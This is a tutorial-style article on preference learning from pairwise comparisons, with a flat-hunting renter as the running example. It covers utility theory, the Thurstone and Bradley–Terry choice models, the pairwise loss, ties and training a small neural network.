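# Learning a utility function from human comparisons with a small neural network

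## Utility functions, comparisons and what the network is asked to predict

Preference learning from comparisons estimates how much a person values each option on a list, using only their answers to the question "which of these two is better?" A program gives every option a number, adjusts the numbers until the differences between them predict the answers, and recommends the option with the highest number. The models of choice behind it come from psychology and economics. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook on the wider field, covers their use in robotics and language models. The simplest case has one person, one finite list and a small neural network.

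Suppose a renter is choosing among 40 flats. Each listing gives eight facts: rent, floor area, number of rooms, minutes to work, storey, year of construction, street noise, and whether there is a balcony. The renter cannot say how ten extra square metres compare in value with a quieter street, but can usually say which flat is better when shown two listings side by side. Forty flats make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and the renter will answer about 300 questions before losing patience.

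The 40 flats are the *candidate set*, and each flat is a *candidate*. The eight facts about a flat, written as numbers, are its *feature vector*. Each answer from the renter is a *comparison*. A flat's *utility* is a number for how much the renter values it. Nobody, including the renter, observes utilities, so a program can only estimate them. Its estimate of a candidate's utility is that candidate's *score*.

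### Order and distance

A utility function is *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers is meaningful. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. A person's preferences over a finite list of items have an ordinal utility function if the person can rank any two items, ties allowed (completeness), and ranks A at least as high as C whenever they rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C (transitivity).

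A *cardinal* utility function also represents the relative sizes of the differences between options. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but on both scales the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30. Likewise, replacing a cardinal utility function u with a·u + b, where a is positive, loses no information. Ratios of utility differences are meaningful because they stay the same under this change, while ratios of the utilities themselves generally do not.

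The renter needs only the order of the flats to pick the best one, but when the choice involves risk, the distances between their utilities matter too. Suppose the renter can sign for flat B today or hold out for the better flat A, which may go to someone else and leave only flat C. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C isn't enough to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why. A coin flip between utilities of 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin flip between 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better. The renter can also use distance to decide when to stop comparing flats, because if the top two are nearly equal, fifty more questions about them are wasted.

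### The von Neumann–Morgenstern recipe

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how cardinal utilities could be derived from preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield one outcome with a known probability and another otherwise. Their theorem assumes that a person's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both sides of a choice never reverses the preference. A person who meets these conditions has a utility function whose probability-weighted average, the expected utility, ranks every lottery as the person does. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. The person does not have to calculate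 anything for the theorem to hold, and real people may or may not meet its conditions.

The proof also gives a method for measuring utilities. The person ranks every outcome from worst to best, and we give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For each outcome in between, the person chooses between getting it for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We vary p until the person is indifferent between the two, and that p is the outcome's utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

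Every step of the recipe is difficult with real people, starting with the list of options, which is too long unless someone shortens it. Eight features with only five levels each describe 5⁸ = 390,625 possible flats, and a utility function for flats in general has to cover all of them. Restricting the recipe to 40 candidates makes it feasible, but then it gives no utility for a flat that comes on the market tomorrow.

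Sorting fails because people contradict themselves. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, participants who faced the same two-way choice twice gave the same answer 80.48 per cent of the time. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite an average of 75 to 85 per cent for risky choices. Consistency is lower when the options are nearly equal. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects who repeated a choice close to their point of indifference gave the same answer 70.8 per cent of the time. All of these choices involved risk, and a choice without it, such as between two flats, may be easier.

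Still, a rough calculation shows how such error rates affect a sort. If each answer independently matches the renter's settled preference with probability q, two answers to the same question agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 80 per cent puts q at about 0.89. Adding a flat to a sorted list of 39, by comparing it with the middle flat, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on, takes five or six answers. The chance that all of them are right is roughly one in two. Real errors do less damage than this suggests, because they cluster in pairs of flats the renter likes almost equally, where a mistake moves a flat by only a place or two. But an ordinary sorting procedure never rechecks an answer.

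The lottery step is the worst of the three. Thirty-eight flats lie between the best and the worst, and finding p to the nearest five percentage points takes four or five questions per flat if each question halves the remaining range, or 150 to 190 questions about imaginary gambles with homes. People also find it hard to jump back and forth between high and low probabilities, so *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* raised the chance of the good outcome step by step from the bottom. That method would take the renter about ten questions per flat, or nearly 400 in all.

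Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, asked 407 Korean adults to choose between living with a liver disease and a lottery, a treatment that would bring full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. In these lotteries, 125 participants (31 per cent) gave a more severe disease a higher utility than a milder one at least once, compared with 84 when they rated the diseases on a scale from 0 to 100. A failure rate of 31 per cent is high, even though the lotteries offered somewhat more room for error because each person valued five diseases by lottery and only four on the scale.

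Even consistent answers may not reveal a person's utility function. *QALYs without bias*, a study of health valuation, found that people weighed losses much more heavily than gains and distorted probabilities. Both tendencies shift the p at which they become indifferent. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) cite work in which about 80 per cent of participants followed prospect theory, a descriptive model that includes both distortions, and 20 per cent maximised expected utility. An analyst can correct for the distortions, but doing so attributes to people preferences they did not state, which Cooper and colleagues treat as a real objection.

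One repair keeps the lotteries but no longer requires exact answers. Chen and Liu model each choice as expected utility plus a random error, and look for the utility function that makes the observed choices most probable. A simpler repair drops the lotteries and uses the errors to estimate how far apart two utilities are. A renter who would pick flat A over flat B nineteen times in twenty presumably sees a bigger difference than one who would pick it eleven times in twenty. The network has to predict this chance of picking the first candidate of a pair, called the *preference probability*, from the difference between two scores. The resulting scale is cardinal, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to match the lottery scale, which reflects how much risk the renter would take to get the better flat rather than how reliably the renter tells the two apart.

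### Comparing instead of rating

The renter can compare two flats without using a scale. They could instead mark each flat out of ten, but the usual objection is that marks are inconsistent. Different people use the same scale differently, and a renter who has just seen three damp basements may mark the next flat generously.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on the same five criteria using both comparisons and ratings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and criterion. Overall agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments per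 method. However, these figures measure agreement between experts, and here there is only one renter. The only part of the gain that carries over is the part that comes from drift in one person's rating scale, which the study does not isolate.

Each comparison can be quicker to make than a rating, but using comparisons doesn't always save time overall. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) timed five people judging paintings. The raters averaged 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per rating, but agreed with one another less when comparing. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found better agreement with comparisons but no significant saving in time, and suggests that comparing saves more time when the judgment takes more thought. At the speeds measured for paintings, 300 comparisons would take the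 renter about 54 minutes, while rating each of the 40 flats once would take about 18.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, argue for using both ratings and comparisons. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings show with little effort which candidates are worth comparing. Comparisons then separate the close ones, which is the hardest part of the choice and the part they do better than ratings. A renter who starts with comparisons alone will use some of them on pairs such as the two worst flats, where even a clear answer hardly helps to find the best.

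A comparison also doesn't record how much better one option is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm using only such comparisons can reliably find the language model that people most prefer, because choosing between models means trading a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. They collected 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay to supply the missing information. Their result concerns whole models, and a single list of flats can still be ranked from comparisons, but the ranking won't show how large the differences are. It also won't show whether any of the flats are good, since the renter could find all 40 dreadful and still give the same answers. Adding the renter's present home to the list as a forty-first candidate would at least show which flats are worth moving for.

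A comparison also doesn't record the reason for a choice. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals*, a survey that asked people to value states of health, one respondent said they were "frustrated as I couldn't explain my choices". If the renter turned down a flat because of the noise, the program has to infer that from the noise levels of the flats the renter chose and rejected.

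### A score table and a score network

The simplest way to store the renter's utilities is a *score table*, which has one free number for each of the 40 flats and uses no features. After each comparison, the program raises the winner's number and lowers the loser's. The table doesn't record why a flat scores well, and a flat that is never compared keeps its starting number.

A *score network* instead stores a rule for computing a flat's score from its feature vector, and it applies the same rule to every flat. Training the network on the renter's preference for a quiet flat over a noisy one changes the rule, so the scores of other quiet flats change too. Whether a table would do as well on a fixed list depends on how well the features predict the renter's preferences.

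The rule here is a *multilayer perceptron*, the oldest and simplest kind of multi-layer neural network. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. This is usually the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer has a single unit, without a ReLU, whose output is the score.

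A toy version with two features and two hidden units (units between input and output) shows what the ReLU is for. Rescale floor area and commute so that the average flat has 0 on both, and let the network compute

- h₁ = ReLU(area + 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(commute − 1)
- score = 0.8·h₁ − 1.5·h₂

Flat A is large and remote, with area 1 and commute 2. Its hidden units give 1.5 and 1, and its score is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. Flat B is smaller and closer, with area −0.2 and commute 0.5. Its hidden units give 0.3 and 0, and its score is 0.24. The second unit is zero for commutes up to 1 and lowers the score only beyond that, so the network can represent a renter who doesn't mind a twenty-minute commute but hates a fifty-minute one. A weighted sum of the features would have to subtract the same amount for every extra minute.

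The weights start out random, and *gradient descent* improves them. The program measures how badly the current scores fit the renter's answers with a single number, the *loss*. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the renter prefers flat A, which the toy network scores 0.54 below flat B. Raising the weight 0.8 by a small amount improves A's score relative to B's by 1.2 times that amount, since h₁ is 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B. For the weight −1.5, the factor is 1. Raising each weight by a tenth of its factor gives 0.92 and −1.4, and A now scores only 0.30 below B. A real run also adjusts the weights inside the hidden units, and goes through all the comparisons many times.

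Bethi and colleagues built a much larger network of the same kind to predict preferences between paintings. A separate network, already trained on photographs, turned each painting into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. A feature vector produced this way is called an *embedding*. A scoring network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units then reduced the embedding to one score. It used the same weights for both paintings in a pair, and the difference between their scores predicted which one the rater would prefer. The training comparisons were derived from existing human ratings. The scoring network has about 1.2 million weights, while a network for the renter's eight features with one hidden layer of 16 units needs only 161 weights and constants.

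A network of that size trains on 300 comparisons in seconds on an ordinary laptop, but the renter needs most of an hour to supply them. *Sample-efficient* therefore means getting good scores from few human answers, however much computing that takes. A method that needs 150 answers is twice as sample-efficient as one that needs 300.

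## From a noisy choice to a training loss

Models of noisy choice explain the renter's inconsistent answers by separating a flat's utility, which stays fixed, from its perceived value, which varies from one comparison to the next. Let u_A and u_B be the utilities of flats A and B. The renter perceives u_A + e_A and u_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are random errors, and picks the flat with the higher perceived value. That flat is A whenever

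e_B − e_A < u_A − u_B.

The right-hand side is the *margin*, Δ. The preference probability is therefore the chance that the difference between the two errors is less than Δ, and its formula depends only on how the errors are distributed.

### Gaussian noise: the Thurstone model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked this out for errors that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their difference is also normal, with variance 2σ². So

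P(A over B) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than x. Thurstone used the formula in the other direction, to get from proportions to distances. With σ as the unit, the distance between two items is 1.4142·x, where x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion. If the renter picked A over B in 76 per cent of many repeated comparisons, x would be about 0.707, and A would lie one unit above B.

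Programmers often write the normal distribution function with the error function, erf. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the preference probability in this form as ½ + ½·erf(Δ/(2σ)). One informal derivation that circulates online gives it as erf(Δ), which can't be right because erf runs from −1 to 1. Two equally good flats would each win with probability zero, and the worse flat of a pair would have a negative probability of winning.

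In Thurstone's general law, each item can have its own noise level, σ₁ or σ₂, and the two errors can have a correlation r, so x is multiplied by √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) instead of 1.4142. The correlation is positive when a generous mood raises the perceived value of both items, and negative when a good item makes the other look worse (a contrast effect). Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero for complex items such as handwriting samples, and flats are at least as complex. A correlation that is the same for every pair would only change the unit.

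The assumption of equal noise is harder to justify. A renter's opinion of a flat may vary more from day to day if the flat is in an unfamiliar district than if it is on the renter's own street. Thurstone recommended the equal-noise formula only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal noise to be more useful. The score network still assumes equal noise because it has only one output per flat.

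### Gumbel noise: the Bradley–Terry model

Using a Gumbel distribution for the errors instead gives a simpler formula. Statisticians use this distribution to model the largest of many random draws, and it looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. A standard Gumbel error is less than x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

Hold A's error at some value x. The renter then picks A if e_B is less than x + Δ, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + Δ))). To get the overall probability, we average this over all values of x, weighting each by its Gumbel density, exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)). Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the average into an easy integral:

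P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t)·exp(−t·exp(−Δ)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The result is the *logistic function* of the margin, and a model that uses it for the preference probability is a Bradley–Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, started from a positive "worth" w for each item rather than from noise. They set the chance that A beats B to w_A/(w_A + w_B), which is the same formula when w = exp(u). In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley writes that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo apparently proposed it first, for chess tournaments, in 1929.

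There is no particular reason to think a renter's errors follow a Gumbel distribution, but the formula has other justifications. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews them and adds another, that the model maximises a measure of simplicity under plausible constraints. The Gumbel assumption is still useful for checking that the model is coherent. With three flats, A, B and C, the A–C difference in errors must equal the sum of the A–B and B–C differences, yet the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Sun and colleagues point out that the A–B and B–C differences aren't independent, since both contain B's error, and that Gumbel errors make all three differences logistic.

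The choice between the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's matters little in practice. If σ√2 is 1.702, their probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point, and Bradley reports very similar results in applications. In relative terms, they differ more in the tails. At a margin of 5, the worse flat wins about once in 150 comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model and once in 600 under Thurstone's. The choice also slightly changes the ratio between margins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is log(19) = 2.94 if a renter picks one flat over another nineteen times in twenty, and log(11/9) = 0.20 if the renter picks it eleven times in twenty. The first margin is about 15 times the second under this model and about 13 times under Thurstone's.

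Both models strongly restrict how preferences can combine. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so if A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, A must beat C nine times in ten. For the renter's 40 flats, 39 score differences fix all 780 preference probabilities. Bradley checked the Bradley–Terry model against 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of a product. The second version had beaten the first 112 times in 140, the fitted model predicted 116, and a test of overall fit gave no reason to doubt the model. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well, and when it failed, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked. It might fail for the same reason on a list of 39 flats and one houseboat.

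### The pairwise loss

Thurstone's method needs a proportion for every pair, but a renter who answers 300 questions about 780 pairs will see most pairs once or never. The program instead looks for the scores that make the whole set of answers most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. If the answers are independent of one another once the utilities are fixed, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison then adds

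loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s_win − s_lose)))) = log(1 + exp(−(s_win − s_lose))),

where s_win and s_lose are the scores of the flat the renter picked and the flat the renter turned down. This is the *pairwise loss*. It is also the *cross-entropy* that programmers use to train any two-way classifier, −y·log(p) − (1 − y)·log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first flat wins and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. One of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the pairwise loss.

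Suppose flat A has a score of 1.2 and flat B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.690. If the renter picks A, the loss is −log(0.690) = 0.371. If the renter picks B, it is −log(0.310) = 1.171. The two losses differ by 0.8, the same as the scores. The loss for a surprising answer therefore grows with the gap between the scores, but no faster than linearly.

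Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with each score. Differentiating gives −(1 − p) for the winner and +(1 − p) for the loser, where p is now the probability the model gave to the answer observed. Each answer therefore pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount, which is the probability the model had given to the opposite answer. With a step size of 0.1, the two possible answers have these effects:

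| Renter's answer | Push on each score | New score of A | New score of B | New probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.310 | 1.231 | 0.369 | 0.703 |
| B is better | 0.690 | 1.131 | 0.469 | 0.660 |

The upset moves the scores more than twice as far as the expected result does. But if A really wins 69 per cent of the time, the two pushes cancel on average, since 0.690 × 0.310 upwards equals 0.310 × 0.690 downwards. The scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the real ones. Even there, the loss on this pair averages 0.619, not far below the 0.693 (log 2) that a model would get by always predicting 50 per cent. If a renter has many close pairs, the loss will be high however good the scores are.

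In a score network, each weight changes by the step size, times the push, times the weight's effect on the winner's score minus its effect on the loser's. The earlier step in the toy network, which cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.30, left out the push. The pairwise loss multiplies both weight changes by a push of 0.632, so the weights become 0.876 and −1.437 and the gap shrinks only to 0.39. The steps get smaller as the network's scores come to match the renter's choices.

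Neural networks have used this loss since at least 2005, when *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues) trained a network called RankNet to order the results of a search engine. Training ran both documents of a pair through the network and applied the logistic cross-entropy to the difference between the outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same loss to learn from people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and games.

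### The free zero and the borrowed unit

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4. No number of comparisons can determine where the zero of the scale lies. In the renter's network of 161 weights and constants, the output unit's constant adds the same amount to every score. It cancels out of every difference, so training on this loss never changes it.

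The zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conventions, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to give one chosen item a score of zero. If the renter has added their present home to the list, setting its score to zero is the natural choice, because the network then gives a positive score to any flat it rates above staying there.

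The unit is a bigger problem, because it comes from the noise. If all the utilities and errors doubled, the renter would give exactly the same answers. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) obscures this because it fixes the size of the noise, so that one unit of score is the difference at which the renter picks the better flat 73 per cent of the time. Thurstone openly defined his scale as the spacing of items that makes a person's fluctuations normal, and did not treat the normal curve as a fact about perception.

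Suppose the renter picks flat A over flat B nine times in ten when rested. The margin is log(9) = 2.20. In the evening, when the renter's errors are twice as large, the margin falls to 1.10 and A wins only three times in four. The renter likes both flats as much as before, but every distance on the scale has halved. For the same reason, a careful renter's scores will be more spread out than a careless renter's, so a wider spread doesn't show that a renter cares more about where they live.

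### When no answer contradicts another

Now suppose that the renter prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and answers each question once. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the total loss is 0.753. With scores of 10, 5 and 0 it is 0.013, and with 20, 10 and 0 it is 0.00009. The loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow, and never reaches a minimum. The loss also doesn't determine how the scores are spaced. Scores of 30, 20 and 0 have the same loss as scores of 30, 10 and 0, although the first set places B closer to A and the second places it closer to C.

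In 1957, L. R. Ford proved the exact condition for a score table to have finite scores. As Fang and colleagues state it, however we split the candidates into two groups, each group must contain a candidate that has beaten one in the other group. A single unbeaten flat breaks the condition, even if the comparisons among the other 39 are highly inconsistent. Raising that flat's score always lowers the loss, so its score has no finite optimum. The best flat is the most likely to be unbeaten. With 300 comparisons spread evenly over 40 flats, each flat appears 15 times, and a flat with a 95 per cent chance of winning each comparison has a 46 per cent chance of winning all 15.

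It is harder for a network to raise one flat's score alone, because all the flats share the same weights. But if the network puts every training pair in the right order, multiplying the last layer's weights and constant by ten multiplies every score by ten and lowers the loss. The scores therefore grow without limit here too.

*Early stopping* is one way to bound the scores. The push shrinks as the scores move apart, so the difference between them grows more and more slowly. For a single comparison in a score table, with a step size of 0.1 and both scores starting at zero, the difference reaches about 5.3 after 1,000 steps and 7.6 after 10,000. The drawback is that the difference depends on when the program stops.

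The other way is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large scores or large weights to the loss. If we add 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss for the same single comparison, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.1, or a probability of 0.89. With a multiplier of 0.005 instead, the best difference is 3.9 and the probability is 0.98. Only the penalty differs between the two cases, since the renter's answer is the same. Christiano and colleagues tuned their penalty on comparisons kept out of training, adjusting it until the loss on those was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

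A penalty can also be expressed as imaginary answers. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the scores finite by slightly changing the table of wins, and Bradley describes a Bayesian version that treats the analyst's prior beliefs as the results of an earlier, imaginary experiment. If every pair starts with half a win for each side, one real answer makes the record 1.5 to 0.5, and the margin for that pair taken alone is log(3) = 1.10. Expressing the penalty this way lets the renter judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

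Large margins are hard to estimate accurately even when they are finite. Changing a preference probability from 0.690 to 0.695 raises the margin by 0.02, but a change from 0.990 to 0.995 raises it by 0.70. Thurstone gave proportions near 0.99 less weight for this reason. Sun and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron trained on enough comparisons recovers the true utilities up to a constant, and they recommend comparing items that are fairly close in value.

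### Careless answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes all but vanish when one flat is much better than the other. Real people also misread listings and press the wrong button, and they can do so on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the preference probability to

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

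The probability now stays between 0.05 and 0.95. If a flat wins despite scoring 8 points below its rival, the ordinary pairwise loss is 8, and its gradient with respect to each score has a magnitude of almost 1. When the model allows for random answers, the loss is 3.0 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.006. The magnitude is greatest, at about 0.63, when the winner scored about 1.5 points lower. It shrinks at larger gaps because the answer is more likely to be random under the model.

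This protection also makes the estimated margins larger, especially when one flat nearly always wins. If A beats B in 19 comparisons out of 20, the ordinary model gives a margin of 2.94. Under the model with 10 per cent random answers, the worse flat wins one time in 20 by accident, so carelessness alone explains the single defeat and the margin becomes infinite. At 8 wins out of 10, the margin rises only from 1.39 to 1.61. A rate of 10 per cent may suit paid contractors who spend three to five seconds on each answer, as those of Christiano and colleagues did, but it is probably too high for a renter choosing their own home.

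Some people also favour whichever option comes first. Adding a constant to the margin, positive if the first listing has the advantage, corrects for this and requires only one extra parameter. Showing each flat first in half of its comparisons is a good precaution but, as Bradley notes, does not remove the bias exactly. With a margin of 0.8 and a first-place advantage of 0.5, the better flat then wins 68.0 per cent of the time on average instead of 69.0.

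### Ties

The renter may also find two flats equally good. The easiest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each flat, as both Burges and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues did. The loss for a tie is then the average of the losses for the two possible answers. It is lowest when the scores are equal, so a tie pulls them together. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the pull on each is 0.190. Burges and colleagues found that training on ties made little difference to accuracy on artificial data. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the person could not compare at all, rather than counting them as ties.

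Half-wins do not let the model predict a tie, and two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model do. In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), the renter notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α:

- P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − α)))
- P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ + α))
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson's model (1970) has no threshold. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with a constant ν that sets how common ties are:

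- P(A wins) = exp(Δ/2) / (exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν)
- P(B wins) = exp(−Δ/2) / (exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν)
- P(tie) = ν / (exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν)

In either case, the training loss is again minus the log of the probability the model gives to the observed answer. The program can learn the tie parameter along with the weights. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) does this for the Rao–Kupper model by writing exp(α) as 1 + exp(a), which keeps the threshold positive for any value of a.

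The following probabilities are for a renter who calls half of all equally good pairs a tie, which means α = log(3) and ν = 2.

| Model | Margin 0.8: better flat wins / tie / worse flat wins | Margin 3: better flat wins / tie / worse flat wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.690 / – / 0.310 | 0.953 / – / 0.047 |
| With 10% random answers | 0.671 / – / 0.329 | 0.907 / – / 0.093 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.426 / 0.444 / 0.130 | 0.870 / 0.114 / 0.016 |
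| Davidson | 0.358 / 0.481 / 0.161 | 0.668 / 0.298 / 0.033 |

At a margin of 3, Davidson's model still predicts a tie in 30 per cent of comparisons, against 11 per cent for Rao–Kupper. Part of that gap would disappear in fitting, because the scores are scaled separately for each model. Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in applications.

If a renter skips questions, the choice between Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model affects whether a program can ignore the ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as a gate followed by a choice: the gate determines whether there is a tie, and if there isn't, the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula determines the winner. Discarding the ties therefore leaves valid Bradley–Terry data, although it loses the information that the tied flats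 are close. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't separate in this way. At a margin of 0.8, it gives the better flat 77 per cent of the decisive answers, so a program that ignored the ties would overestimate the margin as 1.18.

Recording a tie as a win is worse than discarding it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained language models directly on comparisons, without a separate score network. Translations and summaries got worse when near-equal pairs were added with one side marked as the winner, but no such decline appeared when the same pairs were labelled as ties and either tie model was used. An interface that forces the renter to choose also marks a winner in near-equal pairs, though those choices should at least be split between the two sides.

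*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats the Bradley–Terry, Thurstone, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models as versions of one loss and proves error bounds for neural networks trained on any of them. The bounds require that the chance of a wrong answer falls to zero as the margin grows, and that the loss curves upwards everywhere as a function of the score difference. A constant rate of random answers violates both conditions, so the bounds don't cover it.

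### If only the order matters

Since the right order is enough to pick the best flat, Sun and colleagues ask only for *order consistency*, which means that the candidate with the higher utility in any pair also has the higher score. They assume only that people are more likely to answer correctly when the difference in utility is larger, which holds for both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model. They then prove that scores which agree with nearly all of the noisy answers must also mostly agree with the true order. The bound is too weak to help the renter. To guarantee even 75 per cent agreement with the true order, the scores would have to match 99.75 per cent of the answers. If about one answer in nine is wrong, as the repeat rates for risky choices suggested, scores could match that many only by fitting most of the wrong answers too.

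Their alternative to the pairwise loss is more practical. It splits each comparison into two separate examples, a flat labelled "winner" and a flat labelled "loser", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one flat's features. The *classification loss* for a comparison is

log(1 + exp(−s_win)) + log(1 + exp(s_lose)).

The score is now the logarithm of a flat's odds of winning against a random opponent. Adding a constant to every score now changes the loss, because a score of zero means the flat wins half of its comparisons. The two scores also no longer change by equal amounts after a comparison. If A, with a score of 1.2, beats B, with 0.4, A goes up by 0.231 times the step size and B goes down by 0.599 times the step size.

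Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs, using each trained model to choose the best of 500 responses from a language model. The classification loss generally did better, and its performance fell less as errors became more common. The pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the answers were wrong. The renter's error rate of roughly 11 per cent is close to that boundary, so the result doesn't clearly favour either loss. The experiments also used simulated annotators and at least 5,000 comparisons per run, so the findings may not apply well to 300 answers from one person.

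The classification loss ignores how strong a flat's opponents are, a weakness that doesn't show when pairs are chosen at random. In a score table, a flat that wins half of its comparisons against the five best flats gets a score of zero, and so does a flat that wins half against the five worst. The pairwise loss takes the opponents' scores into account and ranks the first flat far higher. A network can correct some of this through the features, but the classification loss is still a poor choice for a program that deliberately asks most of its questions about the leading candidates.

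Training with the pairwise loss also aims for *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that flats with a predicted 69 per cent chance of winning do win about 69 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues call this a potentially harder problem than getting the order right. Tripling every score, for example, changes neither the order of the flats nor the *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order. But a pair with a true probability of 0.690 now gets a prediction of 0.917, and its average loss rises from 0.619 to 0.831, which is worse than the 0.693 for always predicting 50 per cent. A renter who trusted the inflated scores would think the choice nearly certain and stop comparing the two flats too early, although the lower-scored flat would still win about three times in ten.

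## The network: inputs, size and training

Because every flat shares the score network's weights, a single answer from the renter can change all 40 scores.

### One comparison, step by step

In the toy network example, the renter prefers flat A to flat B, but the same weights give A a score of −0.3 and B a score of 0.24. The pairwise loss for this difference gives a push of 0.632. Using that push to update only the two output weights narrowed the gap to 0.39. Updating the hidden units' weights as well changes the scores much more. The second hidden unit computes ReLU(commute − 1), so its weight on commute is 1. A's commute is 2 and the unit's output weight is −1.5, so raising the commute weight lowers A's score by 3 times the increase. B's score doesn't change, because its commute is too short to activate the unit. The commute weight's effect on A's score relative to B's is therefore −3.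 Multiplying this by the push and a step size of 0.1 gives −0.19, which lowers the weight to 0.81. Once the program has updated every weight this way, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.29, so this one comparison has reversed their order.

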